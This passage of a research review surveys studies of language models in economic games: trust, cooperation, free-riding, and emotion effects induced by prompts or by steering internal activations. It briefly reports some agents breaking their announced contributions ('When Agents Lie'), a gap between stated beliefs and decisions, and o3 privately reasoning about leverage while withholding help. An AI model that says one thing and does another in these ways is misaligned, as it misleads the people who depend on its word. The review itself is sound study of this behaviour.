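Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent, but they did not test any. Some evidence from outside trust games supports this. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

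In their main test, Yamin and colleagues check whether a model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probabilities. If a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of disease but chooses treatment more often for the group that turns out to be ill, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out. They found such information, so the stated beliefs were incomplete, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The test requires no assumption about the model's preferences, which makes it useful for trust games, where a transfer might reflect generosity as much as expected repayment.

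In games with a clear best move, Sobotka and colleagues found that models earned less than they would have by playing the best responses to their own stated beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent OpenAI model, this gap mostly disappeared when the game had two possible actions but returned when it had three. More capable models seem to act more in line with their stated beliefs, at least in simple games.

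### Changing generosity from the inside

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can study its choices without relying on its statements. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of giving inside Llama 3.1 8B. They had it divide $100 in the dictator game under two prompts that differed by one word. The model gave away an average of 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish", and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

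The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate signals called features. They picked out 2,048 features, about 0.024% of the total, that differed consistently between the two prompts. To test whether these features affect giving, they ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those from the selfish prompt.

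The features with the largest effect were those relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems. Replacing these 328 features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing 328 features from the same set that fitted neither type of task reduced giving by only 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the feature differences into a single adjustment and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Without it, the model sent 16.4% of its money in the trust game. The adjustment raised this to 43.2% in the generous direction and lowered it to 2.8% in the selfish direction. It barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't just push all numbers up or down.

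The adjustment came from a game in which nobody can repay anything, yet it strongly affected transfers in the trust game. This fits the earlier evidence that much of what looks like trust in these models is generosity. The unadjusted model even sent far less in the trust game than it gave away in the dictator game, the opposite of the human pattern. (The dictator prompt asks the model to "divide" the money, which may suggest an even split.)

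The experiment shows that changing these features is enough to change how much the model gives, but not that they normally determine the amount. The researchers found the features by contrasting the words "generous" and "selfish", so the adjustment might have much the same effect as adding one of those words to the prompt. The model answered only with a number, so we can't tell whether a written explanation would have reflected the change. Researchers could next apply the adjustment while the model writes out its beliefs and check whether the text changes along with the amount.

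The particular features are specific to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but *Social Priors* reports that altering emotion-related internal activity in Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, also changes how much it sends.

### How GPT-J represents trust

*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model associates with trust, without having it play a game. The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, because its internal activity is fully open to inspection. GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which one software engineer, Katherine, trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she doesn't. The researchers took the difference between GPT-J's average activity on the two sets as the model's representation of trust. They built representations of related concepts in the same way and measured how similar each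 was to the one for trust, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Confidence scored 0.92 and competence 0.85. Risk scored −0.85, although one of the five theories of trust the researchers considered treats willingness to take risks as part of trust. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory matched best, with an average of 0.73, just ahead of Stephen Marsh's at 0.70. Castelfranchi and Falcone define trust through beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and predictability.

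That ranking is fragile. Debnath and colleagues also count how many of each theory's concepts pass a threshold of 0.6. Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory has the most, with eight, but it also has the longest list, with ten concepts. Another theory has a slightly higher proportion above the threshold, with five out of six.

The method also seems very sensitive to wording. Stories in which Alice is willing to help Katherine with her work scored 0.89, while stories in which Alice kindly helps her and expects nothing in return scored −0.14. It is hard to believe that these two ideas relate to trust so differently. The gap more likely comes from differences in the stories themselves, including the unwilling or spiteful behaviour used as the contrast.

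GPT-J made no decisions in this study, and the researchers did not alter its internal activity, so the results can't show that it uses its representation of trust to make choices. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) found that simple readouts can also detect trust-related information in LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. Newer models probably represent trust in some form too, but GPT-J's similarity scores are weak evidence of which concepts those models connect with trust.

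## Do they cooperate as people do in repeated and group games?

Language models rarely cooperate at the same rate as people in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Some almost always cooperate and others almost never do, and the same model can shift most of the way from one extreme to the other when researchers describe the game differently. Models also tend to react less than people do to a change of partner or to the chance of another round.

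### GPT-4 after one defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the results describe early systems.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. The prompt told players there would be ten rounds. Two selfish players would therefore defect in every round. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both would defect in that round. That removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one.

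One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every later round, and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have finished with 72 points and the program with 82. Defecting after the first round therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's total by 54.

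Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish. The scores they report support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 also cooperated and earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by always defecting. Its play fits a rule game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good.

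The researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the currency, but GPT-4 still almost never cooperated again after the other player defected. Telling it about the opponent changed its behavior much more. When they said in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response and earns 95 points. When they said the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started to cooperate again after a defection, as people do in similar experiments.

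In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) criticised early studies of this kind, including the first version of this study, for using short games and assuming that the models understood the rules and the history of play. A prediction test in a second game addresses part of that criticism for GPT-4.

### Predicting a partner without adjusting to it

In the battle of the sexes, two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. When they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People often solve this problem by taking turns.

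Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the players matched in half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. If it had matched the program's choice each round, it would have earned 85 points (5 × 10 + 5 × 7).

GPT-4 could nonetheless predict the program's next move. It was right from round five onwards when asked during the game, and from round three when asked about the same history as an outside observer. But it did not use these predictions to choose its own moves. Weisz and Campbell found the same gap between prediction and play in many open models.

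The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a prompt they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate from round five, and the share of rounds in which the players matched rose from 50% to 80%. Without this prompt, its predictions had also become reliable by round five. The prompt therefore seems to have led GPT-4 to act on its predictions, and there is no sign that it improved them.

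Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play both games for ten rounds each. They told participants that their partner might be a person or an AI, but everyone played GPT-4, either as normal or prompted with social chain-of-thought. With the prompt, pairs chose the same option more often in the battle of the sexes, and the human players earned about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the human players' scores did not measurably change. Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was a person.

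This experiment shows that the prompt made GPT-4 a better partner, but no two people played each other, so we can't tell how GPT-4 compares with a human partner.

### How closely do models match human choices?

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly with people by repeating an experiment from a 2014 games festival in Barcelona. More than 500 visitors had played single-round games against random opponents. Two cooperators always got 10 points each, and two defectors got 5 each. Across the 121 games, a lone cooperator got from 0 to 10 points and a lone defector from 5 to 15. Some of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does.

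The researchers had three small open models play the same games and compared each model's cooperation rates with the visitors' rates and with the Nash equilibrium.

| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

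The equilibrium already correlates with human play at 0.78, so a model adds something only if its correlation is higher. Llama's was higher, but Qwen's only barely exceeded 0.78.

Llama also departed from self-interest in a way that people do. The visitors cooperated at distinctly high rates only in games where a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the defector, and Llama had the same tendency. A selfish player would also cooperate in some games where a lone cooperator earns less than the defector. For example, if mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone cooperator gets 6 while the defector gets 8, a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does.

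Despite the correlation of 0.89, Llama's cooperation rate in a given game typically differed from the human rate by about 18 percentage points. Some of that difference is noise, because Llama played each game only 20 times.

Llama's match with the human results also took a lot of preparation. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern emerged after they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to throw out answers with mathematical or logical errors. They also rewrote the instructions to stress that only a player's own points count, because the models kept trying to beat the other player. The human results already existed when they made these choices, so the match partly reflects fitting the procedure to those results. But Mistral and Qwen matched people much less closely under the same procedure, so it doesn't guarantee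 a human-like result. The researchers also simulated 320 games that the visitors never played and registered a plan to try them on people, which will be a better test.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and compared them with people from a 2022 experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when the partner kept changing. That drop makes sense because players can reward or punish a partner only if they meet again.

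None of the models reproduced the human drop in cooperation when partners change. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones. Phi Mini MoE and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

Qwen's perfect cooperation is surprising because the same model stayed close to the Nash equilibrium in the Barcelona games, and the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The answer format may be responsible. Gao and Raffo required a single character, B for blue or Y for yellow, and blue always meant cooperation, so a model biased towards answering B would appear perfectly cooperative. Each figure also comes from a single run, and in the version with changing partners the model faced a copy of itself without memory. The experiment is good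 evidence that these set-ups can't replace human subjects, but weaker evidence of how cooperative the models are.

Cooperation can also depend on how many past rounds the model sees. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. In one game, without written reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost all the time, however many rounds it saw. For a model like gpt-oss-20b, the number of rounds the experimenter shows could determine whether it looks more or less cooperative than people.

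### The chance of another round

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested how models respond to the chance of further rounds. They copied a 2005 human experiment in which the game continued after each round with a known probability δ. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 10.

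Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating then earns 65 in every round, while defecting earns 100 once and 35 in each later round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays if

65/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 35δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 35/65, or about 0.54. Selfish players could therefore keep cooperating when δ is 0.75, but not when it is 0 or 0.5.

| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
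|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 31% | 100% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 48% | 100% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 37% | 99% | 4% |

People cooperated four times as often at 0.75 as at 0, while the models' average hardly changed. That average equals the human rate at 0.75 only because Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. Taken alone, it would give the false impression that the models behave like people.

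Merely mentioning the chance of future rounds also affected cooperation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero, but only 37.5% of the time when the prompt announced one round, even though both prompts describe a one-round game.

### Why keeping one's money pays

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common project. The experimenter doubles the project's points and divides them equally among the four players.

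A contribution of 100 points becomes 200 and is split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets only 50 back. A player therefore ends with 50 points more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. If the other three all contribute, a player who joins them ends with 200 points, while one who keeps the money ends with 250, the original 100 plus 150 from the project. If nobody else contributes, the totals are 50 and 100.

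A player who keeps 100 points gains 50, but each of the other three loses 50, so the group loses 100 points overall. If all four players contribute everything, they end with 200 points each, compared with 100 each if they all keep everything.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a model can therefore find the selfish answer without forecasting what anyone else will do.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

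Li and Shirado had each of eight models play this single-round game 100 times. They paired ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developer.

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

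The models in the first three pairs may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 steps before answering. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

Both tests may have influenced the model in ways other than giving it more time to think. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the game's instructions. Asking the model to reconsider can also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

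A model that free-rides isn't necessarily less like a person than one that cooperates. Affonso cites human averages of about 37% cooperation in single-round prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 37.7% of the available money in public goods games. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time and o1 16%. Both rates are far from 37%, but o1's is much closer.

GPT-4o's cooperation rate in Li and Shirado's study should be treated with caution, because the same model cooperated only 22% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' one-round prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, who receives double the amount. Zheng and colleagues kept close to the wording of the human experiment and asked for a reason with each choice. The description of cooperation as giving, the request for a reason and the different payoffs could each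 explain part of the gap. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence about a model unless it is reported with the prompt.

Li and Shirado then formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o alone kept contributing at very high rates, and groups of o1 alone stayed around 20%. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, so both moved towards what the others were doing, as most people do. In groups with two of each model, contributions fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Within a mixed group o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

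### When players can punish

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models that option, following a 2006 human experiment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could spend to reward other players (each token added one to the recipient's total) or punish them (each token removed three).

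| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices for the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% |
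| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one. The three rows for o3-mini complicate the paper's title, though, because the same model contributed more when it reasoned more. That increase is uncertain, since the high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, but it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation.

Models also arrived at low contributions in different ways. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini consistently contributed about half of its tokens, with few or no free-riders. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and cooperation collapsed over time. One of its explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The agents whose contributions declined mentioned equilibrium strategies and free-riding far more often than the cooperative agents. These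 stated reasons fit how they played but may not have caused it.

Llama contributed as much as people did, but it gave only 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people. No model punished more often than it rewarded. A group that relies on rewards may do well when its members are all cooperative copies of the same model, but have little defence against a determined free-rider. This is a guess, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

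Agents can show self-interest even when they lose nothing by helping others, as in the shared task studied in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). On that task, OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever withheld help but still did badly because it handled the task poorly, so weak group results are not always a sign of free-riding.

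### Does this hold for newer models?

Reasoning does not generally make models less cooperative. Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with 48.4% for GPT-5.4 and 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. In a fairly direct comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its thinking version, a far smaller gap than Li and Shirado found for Gemini 2.0 Flash. As with Affonso's trust scores, the exact rates are tentative because not all models faced the same opponents.

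Newer models differ from people more clearly in the last round than on average. People who know when the game ends typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, the last round. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to zero. Gemini's drop suggests that it took into account that its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude may prefer to cooperate, or it may have failed to apply the same reasoning.

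de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found that newer models differ at the end of a game. They used a 20-round prisoner's dilemma from an earlier human study and varied the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expression. One scripted partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The other exploited cooperation, while cooperating just often enough to encourage more of it. In the last round, the behaviour of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

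These newer models based their choices mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. Unlike Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, they cooperated almost every time in the harmony game, where cooperation is best whatever the partner does. Their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore less likely to come from misreading the payoffs.

De Melo and colleagues compared how much the partner's strategy affected cooperation in the three older models and in people. With the other factors set aside, strategy explained 96% of the variation in Claude 3.5's cooperation, 72% in GPT-4o's and 32% in Gemini 2.0 Flash's, against 18% in people's. Part of this difference arises because repeated runs of one model differ less from each other than people do, so any given factor explains a larger share of the variation.

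It is less clear how much 2026 models contribute in public goods games. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds, each announcing its contribution before making it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 went against nearly all of their announcements in the first round and at most about a tenth by the end, while Llama 4 Maverick kept going against more than 80%. These figures measure whether agents kept their word, not how much they gave, and an agent can break its word by giving more than it announced. In another of the paper's games, Llama 4 Maverick announced the selfish option and then chose the cooperative one.

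## Do emotions change their choices as they change people's?

Emotions change language models' choices, but often not in the way they change people's. When researchers tell a model that it is angry, it accepts fewer offers in the ultimatum game, as angry people do. For most other combinations of emotion and game, whether a model's choices change as people's do depends on the model, the language of the prompt and sometimes the run. Some researchers now induce emotion by altering a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, and the results of the two methods only partly match.

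### Telling a model how it feels

Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, had eleven models from 2023 and 2024 play five games with prompts that gave them one of five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness). They compared each model's choices with those it made when the prompt mentioned no emotion, then checked whether the emotion changed its choices in the same direction as psychologists had found in people. *EAI* also includes ethics tests, on which negative emotions made most models less accurate.

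The prompt introduces the emotion in a single sentence. In the dictator game, this sentence names the emotion and adds that it "can affect your choices". The researchers wrote one version that gave no cause for the emotion, one that blamed the other player, and one that blamed something unrelated. The cause of an emotion can matter a lot for people's choices. In one experiment, disgust with the other player changed how people bargained, while disgust caused by something else had little effect.

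### Offers under emotion

The table shows the share of the money that people and five of the models offered. The last column shows how often, across five emotions and two games, an emotion moved a model's offer in the same direction as people's.

| Player | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Shifts that match people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 41% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 48% | 0 of 10 |
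| GPT-4o | 13% | 27% | 4 of 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 27% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 49% | 2 of 10 |

GPT-3.5's offers were fairly close to people's in both games, while GPT-4 split the money almost evenly. GPT-4o gave very little in the dictator game, but it offered 14 percentage points more when the other player could refuse, almost exactly the human increase of 13 points. So the GPT model with the least human-like offers is the one that responded most like a person to the threat of refusal. (GPT-4 had little reason to raise its offer, since few people refuse an even split.)

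Mozikov and colleagues record each emotion's effect as an arrow pointing up or down, or as an equals sign if nothing changed. A model counts as aligned for an emotion and game if its arrow matches the human one. Across all eleven models tested in English, 44 of the 110 arrows for offers match, compared with about 55 expected from choosing up or down at random.

An arrow looks the same for a tiny change as for a large one. This matters for GPT-3.5, which the researchers consider the most human-like model. They ran it five times. The first run reproduces the offers in their main table, but the other four show a different pattern in the dictator game.

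| Emotion | Effect on people's gifts | GPT-3.5's gift, first run | GPT-3.5's gift, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Anger | Up | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| Disgust | Down | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| Fear | Up | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| Happiness | Down | 36.9% | 40.3% |
| Sadness | Up | 33.6% | 33.9% |

In the first run, sadness raised the gift by 0.3 points, which counts as one match with people, and anger lowered it by 11 points, which counts as one mismatch. Fear and sadness both lowered the gift in each of the other four runs, so two of GPT-3.5's six matches disappear. The effect of sadness changed direction mostly because the gift without any emotion was higher in those runs.

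The loss of information is worse for responders in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5 accepted 32% of offers on average without an emotion and 0.1% when angry. Angry people also accept fewer offers, so this counts as a match. But an earlier version of the study with only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024), reports that angry GPT-3.5 refused even offers of nearly all the money. Probably no angry person in the human experiments did that. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made GPT-3.5 accept more of the favourable offers, but still far fewer than made sense. GPT-4 accepted every offer of more than half, whatever its emotion.

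### Which people are the models supposed to match?

The arrows for people are also less reliable than they look. Most come from experiments in which something outside the game, such as a film clip, caused the emotion, so only the prompts with an unrelated cause are a fair comparison. In the earlier version, anger with an outside cause made GPT-3.5 give more in the dictator game, as it does people. Anger with no stated cause or at the other player made it give less, so combining all three kinds of anger into one arrow hides the match with people.

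The paper reports conflicting results on how happiness affects human responders. In its main table, happy people accept fewer offers than usual, but in its appendix they accept more, as in the human study cited in the paper's earlier version. GPT-3.5 accepted 62% of offers when happy, about twice its usual rate, which is a change in the same direction as the human result in the appendix but not the one in the main table.

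Whether the models' response to disgust counts as human-like depends on which human study is used for comparison. All eleven models accepted fewer offers in the disgust condition. The main table marks this as unlike people, because one experiment found that an unrelated disgusting smell made people accept more offers. Another experiment found that disgust made people reject more, and a later study of emotion in reasoning models uses that result as its benchmark, so it counts the same response as human-like.

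### Repeated games, groups and languages

In the repeated games, the models played against simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and tit-for-tat. Anger and fear generally made models defect more in the prisoner's dilemma, and happiness made them cooperate more. Mozikov and colleagues treat the effect of happiness as human-like, citing studies of people. But in the earlier version of their paper, they describe one of those studies as finding that a happy mood reduced cooperation.

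Anger made GPT-4 more accommodating in the battle of the sexes, though it had made the model less cooperative in another game. Without an emotion, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite option, as Akata and colleagues had also found. When Mozikov and colleagues told it that it was angry or afraid, it began by round three to take turns with a program that alternated between the two options, and it earned more. They had expected anger to make it more selfish, although nobody had measured how anger affects people in this game.

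One possible explanation is that an emotional prompt, whatever the emotion, makes GPT-4 repeat its most frequent choice less often. But happiness prompts made the model's choices more selfish, so the particular emotion must matter to some extent.

In the public goods game, the other players were programs that contributed a lot, contributed little, or matched the group's previous average. Proprietary models such as GPT-4 tended to free-ride, especially in the anger and disgust conditions. OpenChat, a small open model, cooperated most, though it and Llama 2 70B often followed no clear strategy. Some of the free-riding came from following the prompt, which told every model to finish with as many tokens as possible.

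None of the models matched people consistently across the games and ethics tests, and how well they matched also varied with the language of the prompt. GigaChat, a model trained mainly on Russian, matched 7 of the 10 human shifts in offers when it played in Russian and 3 when it played in English. GPT-3.5 did better in English, matching 6 shifts compared with 4 in Russian.

Language also changed how much the models offered, often by more than any emotion did. GPT-4o gave 13% in the dictator game in English, 42% in Russian and 48% in German. Command R+, which Cohere designed to be multilingual, gave about half in English and 4% in Chinese. The human averages are not broken down by language, so cultural differences could explain some of the apparent misalignment, although a drop as large as Command R+'s is hard to explain that way.

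### Emotion as part of the strategy

Two studies from 2026 examine how emotion affects the outcome of an interaction. *B3Emo* (Stepin, Mozikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that reasoned about emotion in one of three ways: keeping their emotion hidden, showing it openly, or using it to manipulate the other player.

Manipulation worked best in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, because ambiguous displays of emotion helped to conceal the player's card. In liar's dice, where players bluff about dice that only they can see, emotional reasoning did not consistently help and often hurt. The researchers attribute this to the extra information the models had to handle.

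In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated little with each other. Emotionally attuned models playing with people cooperated about twice as much as models playing ordinary games with each other. Both the partner and the use of emotion differed between these games, so we can't tell how much emotion contributed.

*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) tested five models in bargaining between a buyer and a seller, with one of six emotions assigned to either side. The buyer's emotion mainly affected whether the two reached a deal, while the seller's mainly affected how the bargaining went. This matters to companies that use models to negotiate, since the other side might try to provoke an emotion on purpose. But we can't tell from these results whether a frustrated model bargains like a frustrated person.

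### Changing emotion from the inside

One weakness of naming an emotion in the prompt is that the model may infer what the researchers want. Researchers could instead induce an emotion without mentioning it by altering the model's internal activity, as Zhang and colleagues did with generosity.

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how emotions affect the choices of 23 models of up to 4 billion parameters. They started with people's written descriptions of events that had made them feel emotions such as anger, happiness and fear. They recorded the models' internal activity on these texts and, for each emotion, found a direction that distinguished it from the others. They then added this direction to the models' activity while the models made decisions in seven kinds of game, including the trust game, the ultimatum game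 and the prisoner's dilemma.

Lin and colleagues measure the size of the effect separately from its resemblance to people. Let *y*₀ be the model's normal decision, *y*ₑ its decision under the emotion, and *R* the range of possible decisions. Then:

- The size of the shift is the average of |*y*ₑ − *y*₀| / *R*.
- The human-aligned shift is the average of *d* × (*y*ₑ − *y*₀) / *R*, where *d* is 1 if human studies predict an increase, −1 if they predict a decrease, and 0 if they predict neither.

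Suppose an emotion lowers a model's offer from $5 to $3 out of $10. The size of the shift is 0.2, and the aligned shift is 0.2 if the emotion also makes people offer less, or −0.2 if it makes them offer more.

With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B's decisions shifted by 0.283 on average, of which only 0.067 was aligned shift. Gemma 3 4B's decisions shifted by 0.246, with an aligned shift of zero. The emotions clearly changed both models' decisions, but mostly not in the way they change people's.

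The average shift may not even have been specific to emotion. As a control, the researchers added a random direction to the models' activity. This gave Llama an average shift of 0.291, slightly larger than under emotion, and an aligned shift of 0.004. The other models' figures look similar. So only the small aligned part of the shift can be confidently attributed to emotion.

The aligned part of the shift was largest for responders in the ultimatum game. For example, Zamba2 2.7B had an aligned shift of 0.338 out of a total of 0.481. Aligned shifts were close to zero in an escalation game, where bidders may keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already committed. Lin and colleagues describe some of these as reversals of the human pattern, but values such as −0.015 seem too small to indicate any pattern.

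The method also may not have induced the intended emotions. In a separate check, the researchers altered one layer of a Qwen2.5 model at a time and asked the model to choose a word for its current emotion. The direction for happiness made "happiness" the most likely answer at up to 29 of the 88 layers tested across the Qwen2.5 models, while the direction for fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than 7. The main experiments altered several layers at once, which may have worked better. Still, a weak result for fear in those experiments could mean that the model was never in a fear-like state.

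### Do the two methods agree?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods in one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with reasoning switched on. In one task, the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. Without an emotion, Qwen3 nearly always took the option worth more on average.

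People take fewer risks when afraid and more when angry. Prompting Qwen3 and altering its internal activity both moved it in these directions, but by very different amounts. When the prompt called for even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. Altering its internal activity to induce fear made it gamble less than usual but still more often as the gamble improved, which is much closer to how a frightened person behaves.

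On some tasks, telling a model to feel an emotion and altering its internal activity did not shift its choices in the same direction. Sad people are less bothered than usual by gambles with unknown odds. Altering Qwen3's activity towards sadness had the same effect, but telling it to be sad had the opposite effect. Angry people allocate less money to welfare recipients. Telling Qwen3 to be angry had no consistent effect on its allocations, and altering its activity towards anger made it allocate more.

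Overall, the prompts produced larger shifts in the human direction, and the internal changes produced smaller, less reliable ones with a more human shape.

The games gave clearer results than many of the written scenarios. Qwen3 rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game when sad or disgusted, and gave more in the dictator game when sad. Both results count as human-like, though for disgust this again depends on which human study is used for comparison.

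Both studies found that reasoning tends to strengthen the effect of emotion. Without reasoning, emotion changed the model's style but hardly changed its decisions in many of Tak and colleagues' tasks. In Lin and colleagues' study, 18 of the 23 models shifted more when they reasoned step by step. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias builds up over a long chain of reasoning. But reasoning also increased the average shift caused by a random direction in most of the models, so it may amplify any disturbance to a small model's activity.

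### Knowing about anger and being moved by it

A novelist can work out how an angry character would respond to an insulting offer without being angry. A language model trained on text about many angry people could do the same. Its choices would then match people's, or a caricature of them, because it has learned how anger is supposed to affect people. In people, anger also changes what they notice and how they weigh it, even if they are not thinking about anger.

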